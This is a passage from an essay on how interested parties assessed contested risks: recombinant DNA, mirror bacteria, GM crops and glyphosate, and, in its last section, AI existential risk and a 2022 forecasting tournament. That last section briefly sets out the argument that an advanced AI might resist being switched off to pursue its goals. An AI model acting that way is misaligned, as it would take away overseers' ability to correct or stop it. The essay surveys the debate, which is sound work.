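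After the panel's first meeting in September 2025, its co-deputy chair Masao Tomonaga, a doctor and survivor of the Nagasaki bombing, told reporters that the panel hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The panel had barely begun its work, and neither the Los Alamos nor the Livermore study supports anything close to that claim. The panel's report will be more convincing if a member who expected the soot to stay low in the atmosphere helped write the chapter on fires.

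## Recombinant DNA and scientists who judged their own alarm

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s, and some of them soon warned that an altered gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Researchers could test much of this danger with mice and human volunteers, unlike the danger of nuclear winter. But the people who raised the alarm also wanted to use the technique, and they ended up judging the evidence both for and against the danger.

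The technique relies on enzymes that cut DNA at particular places and leave short "sticky" ends. Two pieces cut by the same enzyme have matching ends, so they can join. A researcher can open a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, insert a foreign gene and put the ring back into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. The usual host was K-12, a strain of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) that came from a patient at Stanford Hospital in the 1920s. Researchers feared that K-12 carrying a toxin gene or a tumor virus's DNA might settle in someone's gut, or pass the new DNA to hardier bacteria that already lived there.

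### A moratorium and a vote

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) traces the dispute to a 1971 phone call. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. The microbiologist Robert Pollack heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and called to object. Berg asked other scientists for their opinions, then postponed putting the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*.

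In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed. The signers had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but their worry deserved some weight because they were halting work they and their friends wanted to do.

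About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. Berg chose the final guest list, and most of the guests were molecular biologists. They knew how to join DNA but often knew little about how infections spread. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked one panel to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics. The panelists sheepishly admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague, William Smith, presented evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to think it through.

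Some scientists wanted stricter rules and others wanted almost none. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), wrote a one-person minority report asking for experiments with animal viruses to wait until safer carriers for the DNA existed. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without the strict categories the panel proposed. On the last morning, the group voted overwhelmingly to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

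The vote decided how scientists would behave, but it couldn't show how dangerous the bacteria were. The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976) quotes the guidelines of June 1976, in which the NIH admitted that hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on", but not known without experimental data. The guidelines banned some experiments and set conditions for the rest. Riskier work needed a more secure laboratory, a host too weak to survive outside the laboratory, or both.

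### Would the bacteria survive in a person?

In tests that Anderson and Smith published in 1975, volunteers swallowed K-12, and it usually disappeared from their stool within days because decades in the laboratory had left it poorly suited to the gut. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, meanwhile bred a much weaker version called χ1776. Other researchers gave χ1776 to germ-free rats and mice, which should be easy to colonize because they have no gut bacteria to compete with it. The researchers found no living χ1776 in the animals for up to two months afterwards.

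Some results were less comforting. χ1776 was supposed to die on contact with bile salts in the gut, but Hunter, Ellwood and Atkinson found in *Bile salt sensitivity of Escherichia coli χ1776* (1978) that its sensitivity varied. In people, some of the weakened strains survived at higher levels than researchers had predicted. A bacterium that lives a little longer has more time to pass on its DNA, even if it doesn't settle permanently.

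In June 1977, about 50 scientists reviewed the evidence at an NIH-sponsored workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. This time the group included specialists in infectious disease. The workshop's chair, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to the NIH's director on July 14 that participants had reached "unanimous agreement" that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. *Legislating the Laboratories*, Sullivan's article for The New York Times that summer, reports that the participants had also heard about tests with human volunteers.

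The date of the letter mattered because Congress was considering laws to control the research. A Senate bill would have created an 11-member commission made up mostly of people who had never worked in biological research. According to Sullivan, 277 participants at two scientific conferences had just signed protests against such legislation. Gorbach's letter gave opponents of the bill a short answer they could quote.

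### What the summary left out

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, and Sheldon Krimsky, a former lay member of the NIH's advisory committee, argue that this public summary went further than the discussion at Falmouth. The participants agreed that K-12 itself was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, but they had not ruled out that it could pass harmful DNA to a hardier strain or hurt the person who swallowed it. A politician who read only the summary could easily miss that these possibilities remained open.

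Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, claims more broadly that social interests settled the controversy while technical problems remained unresolved. Researchers did have such interests. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) cites unpublished NIH figures showing that Stanford's biochemists held about $1.4 million in grants for recombinant DNA projects, and Harvard's researchers about $530,000. An unnamed critic in Time's *Doomsday* joked that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade."

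The same scientists' alarm in 1974 was better evidence than their reassurance in 1977, because raising the alarm went against their interests, whereas calming it helped them get back to work. This doesn't mean they were insincere. Within about four years, several of the original signers had decided that their fear was premature and probably unwarranted, partly because they had finally consulted people who understood gut infections.

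Britain gave some seats on its advisory group to trade union representatives for laboratory workers. Their interest was different because these workers would be the first to fall ill if something went wrong. British policy differed from American policy for about two years, until worries about international competition outweighed the unions' reservations.

### An experiment built to show harm

Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH tried to create something close to the feared accident. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice easily and can cause tumors in rodents. They put its complete DNA into weakened K-12, gave the bacteria to mice, and later checked the animals' blood for antibodies to the virus. If bacteria could deliver a working tumor virus to an animal, this experiment should have been a good way to detect it.

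None of the mice that swallowed the bacteria became infected. Some forms of the joined DNA did infect mice when injected directly, though much less readily than the virus itself. Some of the material also caused tumors in hamsters, a result the team published in *Science* in September 1979.

A clean result in a few mice can be quite informative, because each one receives so many bacteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 mice each swallow a billion bacteria and none becomes infected. If each bacterium has a chance p of causing an infection, then:

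chance of no infections ≈ e^(−p × 20 billion)

This falls below 5% once p is above about 1.5 in 10 billion. A worker who accidentally swallowed a million of the same bacteria would then face a risk below about 1 in 6,700, assuming people were as susceptible as mice. The calculation doesn't apply to a hardier strain, in which a single bacterium could multiply into billions.

Wright mainly criticizes the test for this choice of strain. Grist reports her account of a planning meeting, based on its transcript. One participant said that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology", and the planners settled on weakened bacteria. The test therefore covered a worst case for the inserted DNA, but not for the bacterium carrying it.

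Using K-12 was defensible for testing whether the usual laboratory practice was safe, since it was the strain laboratories used, but it was a poor choice for finding out how bad an accident with *E. coli* could be. At an NIH conference in August 1979, participants suggested testing ordinary gut strains, because it would be much more reassuring if those strains failed to spread DNA. That December, a microbiologist on the NIH's advisory committee complained that nobody had done this. He also thought the polyoma results pointed toward danger, because some of the joined DNA had proved infectious.

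While these arguments continued, the NIH greatly eased the rules for K-12 in January 1979, about two months before Rowe and Martin's team published its main results in mice. In September, the NIH's advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 work. Officials probably knew the early polyoma results, but the order of events fits Wright's view that the rules were already being phased out.

### What decades of use added

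Since then, laboratories have used K-12 in enormous numbers of experiments, and manufacturers began growing it in large tanks in the early 1980s to make human insulin. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, wrote in 1991 that none of the hazards debated at Asilomar had appeared. He also thought it unfair to judge the 1975 decision by what people learned later, which seems right.

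This long record is much stronger evidence than the uneventful start of 2000, which people could credit to computer repairs. Scientists relaxed the precautions on recombinant DNA and did far more of the work, so the precautions can't be the main reason there was so little harm. The record doesn't cover experiments that nobody has tried, and it doesn't show that every altered microbe is safe.

The reassurance turned out to be right about K-12, but a group with the same interests could have reached it even if it were wrong. The experiments gave outsiders better evidence than the group's word, because the researchers' interest in getting grants couldn't change a mouse's antibodies, though it still influenced what they chose to put in the mouse. The NIH could easily have reduced that problem by letting its most worried critics pick the bacterial strain.

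### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now having a similar argument about mirror bacteria, which don't exist. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not control it either.

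A 1992 letter in Science warned that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, according to Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a workshop on the subject. Serious study began only with a working group in 2024. That December, more than 30 scientists from ten countries published a warning in Science, alongside a long technical report. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance".

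Several of these scientists had once hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. This makes their alarm more credible, as with Berg's letter, although giving up a distant ambition is a smaller sacrifice than stopping experiments already under way. They also acknowledged some reassuring points. Their technical report, as quoted in The Debrief, says that the first mirror bacterium would probably be fragile and grow poorly outside the laboratory, but they feared that researchers could then make it hardier with standard methods.

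Detailed opposition is hard to find. *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* reports a search for skeptics, in which the most detailed piece found was by David Manheim, who mostly gave general reasons to doubt newly proposed existential threats. After a close review, Manheim's own estimate rose from effectively zero to around 10%. The biologist Kevin Esvelt also said he had badly wanted colleagues to demolish the hypothesis.

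A skeptic who becomes worried after studying a danger is better evidence that the danger is real than another specialist who was worried from the start. But one or two such skeptics can't show what a large group of them would have concluded.

Much of the open disagreement is about where research should stop. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass saying that pretty much everyone opposes creating mirror life. Mirror molecules, however, could make useful drugs. According to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life*, a British government note separates mirror components from self-replicating cells, while the World Health Organization mentions that some scientists would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, the machinery a cell uses to build proteins. Researchers who make mirror molecules have a strong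 reason to contest that line, but much less reason to spend years checking whether a complete mirror cell would be dangerous.

Official bodies have mostly organized discussion. The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, through which people who wrote the warning have been convening meetings. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), record what participants said, whereas a consensus report gives findings that a committee has agreed on and outside reviewers have checked. The workshop therefore wasn't an independent verdict on the warning.

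RAND, a policy research organization, has examined in more detail what governments should do. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) makes prevention the main aim and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Several American funders have already said they won't pay for attempts to create it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

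That caution seems sensible, since the full worst-case experiment would require building the thing people fear. It also means researchers will never have the kind of evidence from decades of safe use that did so much to settle the argument about K-12. They can still test parts of the case. For example, they could expose human immune cells to mirror proteins, or see how well ordinary bacteria grow in blood and soil when they can use only nutrients that have no handedness. If the bacteria barely grew, a mirror version would probably struggle to find food too. A funder could ask a skeptical microbiologist to choose the tests and ask the scientists who issued the 2024 warning to say beforehand which results would reassure them.

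## Genetically modified crops and research by two camps

Starting in 1994, genetically modified (GM) crops brought recombinant DNA from the laboratory into farm fields. Companies needed evidence that the crops were safe before they could sell them, while campaigners who wanted the crops banned looked for evidence of harm. Both camps have done or paid for research, whereas the people who doubted the Y2K forecasts had almost no sponsors.

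Most GM crops have one or both of two added traits. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make a protein that kills certain insect pests. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive spraying with a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which the seed company Monsanto sold as Roundup.

Developers carry out or pay for most of the safety tests that regulators require. The published research comes from a wider mix of sources. Sánchez and Parrott (2017), in *Characterization of scientific studies usually cited as evidence of adverse effects*, cite a count in which at least 406 of 698 safety reports (58%) had no financial or professional conflict of interest. But outsiders haven't always been free to run their own tests. Diels, Cunha and colleagues (2011), in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*, describe agreements that let a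 company forbid research on its seeds even after they were on sale.

### Company ties and favorable results

Diels and colleagues collected 94 articles on the health risks or nutritional value of GM food and feed. Two of the researchers judged whether each article's conclusions favored the crop, and a third separately checked who had written and funded it. All 41 articles with an author from industry were favorable, compared with 39 of the other 53 (74%). Industry funding by itself made no detectable difference, but only six articles were clearly funded by industry, and about half of the 94 listed no funding source.

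Company scientists would produce this pattern if they shaded their conclusions, but also if they honestly tested safe crops, especially if companies dropped doubtful products early or joined only the studies they expected to go well. Even without the industry articles, favorable results outnumber unfavorable ones by about three to one, so company ties can't explain most of the favorable results in this literature.

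Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, used a much larger sample of 672 articles. The articles were about whether Bt crops control pests (efficacy) and whether that control lasts as pests evolve resistance (durability), so they don't bear directly on safety. Guillemaud and colleagues could tell for 579 of the articles whether a GM crop company had employed an author or helped pay for the work.

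| Topic | Favorable, no company tie | Favorable, company tie |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 57 of 105 (54%) | 81 of 117 (69%) |
| Durability | 69 of 245 (28%) | 42 of 112 (38%) |
| Both | 126 of 350 (36%) | 123 of 229 (54%) |

Articles with a company tie were favorable 49% more often, partly because of the topics they covered. About half of them were about efficacy, where results are usually favorable, compared with 30% of the other articles. If the company-linked articles had been favorable exactly as often as the others on each topic, 42% of them would have been favorable. Choice of topic explains about 6 points of the 18-percentage-point gap. That part of the gap is the effect of one-sided search and involves no bias in how researchers answer a question.

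The other 12 points are harder to explain. Companies might have suppressed bad results or supplied better crops for testing. The result may also have come before the tie to the company, because academics could invite a company co-author after a good result, and a company could take its name off a bad one. Formal models show that a company can skew a field by funding honest researchers whose methods already suit it. Guillemaud and colleagues wanted to run the same test on money from opponents of GM crops, but none of the articles declared any.

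### The studies that campaigners cite

Sánchez and Parrott examined the other camp's evidence. They gathered 35 studies that people often cite as proof of harm, drawing them from four critical reviews and three campaign websites. They put these at fewer than 5% of all published safety studies. Greenpeace had partly funded two of the 35. All 35 declared no competing interests, although 17 gave no information about funding.

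Many of the studies had a basic problem with their controls. Two Italian groups produced 87% of the studies on one herbicide-tolerant soybean, and the larger group never measured isoflavones in the animals' feed. These plant compounds resemble female sex hormones, and their levels vary widely between soybean varieties and growing locations. Isoflavones, rather than the added gene, could therefore explain a difference between mice eating two kinds of soybean.

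These criticisms look fair, but Sánchez works for ChileBio, a group that GM crop developers fund, and the paper examined only alarming studies. Without the same checks on a sample of reassuring ones, a reader can't tell how much worse the alarming ones are. Kelly described the same uneven scrutiny in people reading about the death penalty.

The apparent balance between the two camps also depends on whether people count research groups or papers, because a few groups can write many papers. The Nature Institute describes a 2011 review that found a rough "equilibrium" between the number of research groups reporting that GM crops were as safe as ordinary ones and the number raising serious concerns.

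### Pollen on milkweed

In May 1999, John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in Nature that pollen from Bt corn could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. They dusted the pollen onto leaves of milkweed, the only plant that monarch caterpillars eat. After four days, 44% of the caterpillars on those leaves had died, compared with none on leaves with ordinary corn pollen or no pollen.

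The result got enormous publicity. *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* points out that some effect was predictable, since the protein is meant to kill the caterpillars of moths that eat corn. Regulators had mainly considered endangered butterflies, which did not include the monarch.

The Cornell experiment measured toxicity but not exposure. The caterpillars had nothing else to eat, and the researchers had matched the amount of pollen to field conditions by eye. To estimate the harm to wild monarchs, scientists also needed to know how much pollen lands on milkweed, whether it falls while caterpillars are feeding, and how many monarchs grow up near corn.

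Scientists from universities, government, companies and environmental groups met in early 2000 to work out what to measure. The US Department of Agriculture and a consortium of seed companies then paid into a shared fund, and researchers in several American states and Canada did the fieldwork. They published their results together in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2001.

Milkweed leaves inside cornfields carried an average of about 170 pollen grains per square centimeter, falling to about 14 grains two meters outside the field. Pollen from the main types of Bt corn had no acute effect on caterpillars below about 1,000 grains. One older type, event 176, was toxic at around 10 grains, but it covered less than 2% of the corn area and was already being phased out. Mark Sears and colleagues combined the results into a risk assessment and judged the effect on monarch populations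 negligible.

Most of these tests lasted only a few days. Galen Dively and colleagues, including several people from the 2001 project, dealt with this in 2004 by exposing caterpillars for the whole period when corn sheds pollen. About 24% fewer of them reached adulthood. But only about 2.4% of the breeding population would face such exposure, so:

extra deaths = share exposed × extra deaths among those exposed = 0.024 × 0.237 ≈ 0.6%

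The Cornell scientists had been right that the pollen could harm monarchs. It just reached too few of them to matter much.

The question stayed open longer in Europe, where other butterflies and moths live near corn. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses models that combine laboratory death rates with field measurements of pollen at different distances, as *EFSA is working to advance the environmental risk assessment* explains. Critics were still disputing the modelers' estimates in 2017, and the modelers replied in *Response to Kruse-Plass et al. (2017)*.

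In 2025, EFSA wrote in *Assessment of the 2023 post-market environmental monitoring report* that extremely sensitive species could be at risk from one type of Bt corn. Nobody has found a species that sensitive, mainly because scientists have tested so few non-pest species. EFSA calls the risk hypothetical but still recommends a 20-meter gap between such corn and protected habitats. Feeding the corn's pollen to more species in a laboratory would be a fairly cheap way to reduce the uncertainty.

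### Séralini's rats

In September 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues reported that rats eating herbicide-tolerant NK603 corn, or drinking water containing Roundup, developed more tumors and died earlier than other rats. The paper included photographs of rats with huge tumors. Journalists who wanted to see it before publication had to agree not to show it to other scientists, so the first news stories contained almost no outside criticism.

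The study's main appeal was that it ran for two years, much longer than the usual 90-day test. Its 200 rats were split into groups of ten, with nine treated groups and one control group for each sex. Sánchez and Parrott list its main faults as too few animals, flawed statistics and an unsuitable strain of rat that gets many tumors as it ages, even without treatment.

Comparing nine treated groups with the same small control group is especially risky. Among the females, about 30% of the controls had tumors, compared with 50–80% in the treated groups. Suppose 60% of these rats would get tumors whatever they ate. A control group of ten would still have three or fewer cases about 5% of the time by chance, and then most of the nine treated groups would look worse than the controls. With 50 controls, a rate as low as 30% would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. Higher doses also didn't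 consistently produce more tumors or earlier deaths, as higher doses of a poison usually do.

EFSA rejected Séralini's study within weeks. The journal's editor retracted it in November 2013, saying he had found no sign of fraud but the results were inconclusive. Inconclusive papers usually stay in print, so Séralini's supporters had some reason to call the retraction unequal treatment. Another journal republished the study in 2014.

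In *Conflicts of interests, confidentiality and censorship in health risk assessment*, Séralini's group attacked the critics' motives. It wrote that 75% of the comments sent to the journal in the first week came from plant biologists, several of whom held patents on GM organisms, and that Monsanto employees had at first declared no conflict of interest. But the group had a similar problem, because CRIIGEN, a research organization that supported the work, got money from a foundation that has backed campaigns against GM crops. Regardless of either side's funding, the group's rat study had only ten control rats, too few to learn much from.

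### Three public trials

The European Union and the French government paid for three larger investigations, which cost more than €10 million between them.

| Project | Public funding | What the rats ate | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | EU, about €6 million, including reviews of earlier research | MON810 Bt corn for 90 days or one year | No adverse effects |
| G-TwYST | EU, about €3 million | NK603 corn, sprayed with Roundup or unsprayed, for up to two years | No adverse effects |
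| GMO90+ | France, about €2.5 million | MON810 or NK603 corn for six months | No biologically meaningful effects |

G-TwYST came closest to repeating Séralini's study. Its cancer test had 50 rats of each sex in every group, as international guidelines recommend, and used a strain that tends to live longer than the one Séralini used. GMO90+ looked for early signs of illness in its rats' gene activity and in chemicals in their blood and urine.

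GRACE and G-TwYST asked companies and campaign groups to comment on the projects' plans and conclusions, and published the comments with replies. The project scientists still made the decisions. In an adversarial collaboration, critics would have helped design the trials and said in advance which results would change their minds.

Most opponents didn't accept the findings. Testbiotech, a German group that campaigns for stricter controls on genetic engineering, disputed how GRACE and G-TwYST had interpreted their data and questioned some of the scientists' independence. Séralini continued to defend the 2012 study. The three projects tested the claims about corn fairly thoroughly, but the opponents had a point about the weedkiller. The projects hardly tested those claims, because none of them gave rats Roundup in their drinking water, as Séralini had.

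Even the largest trial could miss a small effect. If the corn gave one rat in 100 a tumor it wouldn't otherwise have had, a group of 50 would have a 61% chance (0.99^50) of containing no extra case. But Séralini had reported a large effect, and a trial of this size would very probably have found it.

### What the National Academies did with critics

The US National Academies reviewed the whole debate in 2016, before the results from G-TwYST and GMO90+ came out. Its committee examined more than 900 publications, heard from 80 speakers, including campaigners against GM crops, and read over 700 public comments. It published a guide showing where the report dealt with each concern people had raised.

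The committee found no substantiated evidence that the GM foods then on sale were riskier to health than ordinary ones. It looked at animal tests and also compared disease rates in North America, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with rates in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. Cancer, obesity, kidney disease and several other conditions followed similar patterns in both places. The comparison is crude because the two regions differ in many other ways, but it would probably have shown a large effect.

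Some of the committee's other findings were less welcome to the companies. It found no sign that GM traits had sped up the long-term growth in US crop yields, and it said weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides were a major problem. It also thought public money should fund an independent follow-up when a reasonably designed early study gives an ambiguous warning.

Critics still questioned the committee's membership. The campaign group Food & Water Watch accused the Academies of being too close to industry. In 2017, Sheldon Krimsky, who had disputed the official summary of the Falmouth workshop on recombinant DNA, and the journalist Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts of interest that the report didn't disclose. The Academies replied that the members had met the organization's rules. The committee had answered its critics' arguments with unusual care,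 but better disclosure could have prevented the argument about its members' patents and research grants.

### A safety review that Monsanto helped write

In late 2025, the journal Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology retracted a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which had found that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) quotes an email in which a Monsanto employee proposed writing another paper for outside scientists, who "would just edit & sign their names", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review that way. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, also objected that the review had relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies although other studies existed. The retraction notice also raised the concern that Monsanto may have paid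 the three men without their disclosing it (Nestle, 2026).

The email had been public since 2017. Van den Berg told Retraction Watch that nobody had complained to him until Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes did in July 2025. They had found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate and that people kept citing it without criticism after 2017. Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, says the acknowledgments properly described Monsanto's role.

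Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, call the retraction censorship, much as Séralini's group did when its own paper was retracted. They point out that the notice identifies no scientific error and that later reviews with fuller data reached similar conclusions. Ten of the 66 authors disclose ties related to glyphosate. Another of the 66, José Domingo, was an editor of the journal that had accepted Séralini's rat study, so the two camps aren't entirely separate.

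Those later reviews count for something, but treating them all as independent findings would mean counting one company's view several times. Helmut Greim, another signer, led one of them. Williams led another, which needed a long correction in 2018 because its authors hadn't fully disclosed Monsanto's involvement. *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a memo indicating that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had also ghostwritten an influential 2013 paper.

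Regulators' assessments are better evidence. The EPA says that its assessment didn't rest on a single study and that it won't rely on the retracted review, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Fresh controversy about the active ingredient in Roundup*. EFSA's *Glyphosate* says that the European Chemicals Agency found in 2022 that classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen wasn't justified, and that the EU has approved it until December 2033. In 2025, the European Commission asked EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency to assess new cancer data from a study by Italy's Ramazzini Institute.

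The World Health Organization's cancer agency had reached a different view in 2015, when it called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Rachel Carson Council, *A Retracted Study on Roundup Reignites Debate Over Its Potential Cancer Risk*). That label covers whether glyphosate can cause cancer at some dose, whereas regulators also consider whether people are exposed to enough of it to cause cancer.

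Governments can sponsor a search for harm too. In November 2026, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses of glyphosate and cancer. SEJ's *RFK Jr. Ally Says New Glyphosate Study 'Backs EPA Into A Corner'* (2026) says that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of glyphosate, had requested one of them together with a former adviser. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) says the analyses contrast sharply with the EPA's position. In *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026), the blogger Health Nerd replies that they contain no new data and don't support much of a link. PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) reported in December that researchers still disagreed.

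The retraction isn't evidence that any GM crop is unsafe to eat. The review was about glyphosate, a weedkiller that is also sprayed on ordinary farms and railway lines, and Bt crops don't depend on it. The retraction matters more for herbicide-tolerant crops, because farmers can spray glyphosate over them as they grow, which exposes farm workers and can leave residues in food. Even for these crops, the retraction removes a reason to feel reassured but adds no evidence of harm.

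### Why the monarch studies settled more

The monarch studies seem to have ended most scientific argument about corn pollen and monarchs, while the feeding trials changed few opponents' minds. One reason is that the monarch dispute depended on a few quantities that both sides needed to know, and anyone who doubted the answer could count pollen grains themselves. Séralini's supporters were also worried about Roundup, longer exposure and the honesty of regulators, and no trial of GM corn in rats could have addressed all of those concerns.

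Karen Oberhauser and John Pleasants, who led two of the 2001 papers, studied monarchs and milkweed and weren't in the seed business. In 2013, they reported that milkweed in the Midwest had fallen by 58% since 1999, largely because farmers were spraying glyphosate on herbicide-tolerant crops, and that monarch numbers had dropped with it. Scientists still argue about how much of the monarchs' decline the loss of milkweed explains. But since Oberhauser and Pleasants were willing to publish that result, they probably hadn't understated the risk of Bt pollen in 2001.

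The 2001 studies also confirmed part of the original warning by showing that event 176 was dangerous to monarchs, and they came out only two years after the Cornell paper. G-TwYST reported six years after Séralini's study. By then, regulators had long since rejected it, and the people who still believed it mostly distrusted official science.

Two cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and the monarch findings were also easier for campaigners to accept. A campaigner could agree that corn pollen was nearly harmless to monarchs and still oppose GM crops for other reasons, but accepting that GM corn was safe to eat would have meant giving up one of the main arguments for banning it.

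## AI risk and the skeptics who studied it

Both sides of the dispute over GM crops did or funded research. But for many years, nearly all the sustained work on whether advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe came from people who thought it could. Since 2022, some skeptics have also spent weeks or months studying the question, so it is now possible to see whether they change their minds.

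### Who made the case, and who paid

The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could set off an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, researchers at MIRI and a few others added that such a machine might pursue goals that conflict with ours. They argued that it might also resist being switched off, because staying on would help it achieve almost any goal, an example of what is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wide audience.

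In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp describe how narrow the study of existential risk had become. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Most of the field was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. By May 2021, two of Bostrom's papers had 1,046 citations in total, while a paper that proposed a different way of thinking about such risks had 24.

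The money also came from a small group. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute's work. Open Philanthropy, founded by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for work on the risks of AI by December 2021, though some of the grants covered lesser dangers.

Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes vital, so they aren't skeptics in the sense used here. They object that people with unusual moral views chose the field's definitions and priorities. Under Bostrom's early definition, for example, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. As a result, few of the people checking the argument about AI started from different assumptions, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

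Critics mostly replied in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any rigorous scholarly work developing the skeptical position, so they reconstructed three common arguments: that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms, that the real danger comes from human failings, and that people would have many chances to step in before a disaster.

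The distraction argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and lets technology executives and politicians steer attention toward the future. The second is that these effects would distract from the harm AI is doing now. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk had caused the investment boom. They think it more likely that ChatGPT led to both the investment and the worry.

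Even if the distraction argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Someone who thinks a subject is a distraction has little reason to spend a year on it, which probably helps explain why so much early criticism was short. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, so even this attempt to set out the skeptics' case properly came partly from the worried side.

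### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought the two sides together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what others in the tournament would say.

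The table shows the median estimates for the period to 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI (AI experts only) | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI (AI experts only) | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

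The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

The format may have been partly to blame. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the original reasoning by then. Another had wanted to set up calls to discuss disagreements in depth, which is hard in a comment thread.

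The experts weren't a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters. Some experts may have left because they found the exercise silly, but others may have left because they had demanding jobs.

Some of the estimates may depend on the format in which people gave them. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, so the effect on them was probably smaller, but nobody measured it in the tournament.

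A shorter account came out in 2025 in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. The Unjournal, which organizes public reviews of research, had evaluated the original and later used an AI model to compare the two versions. According to that comparison, some changes may have followed the reviewers' advice, but the journal version still lacked some of the statistical tests they had requested.

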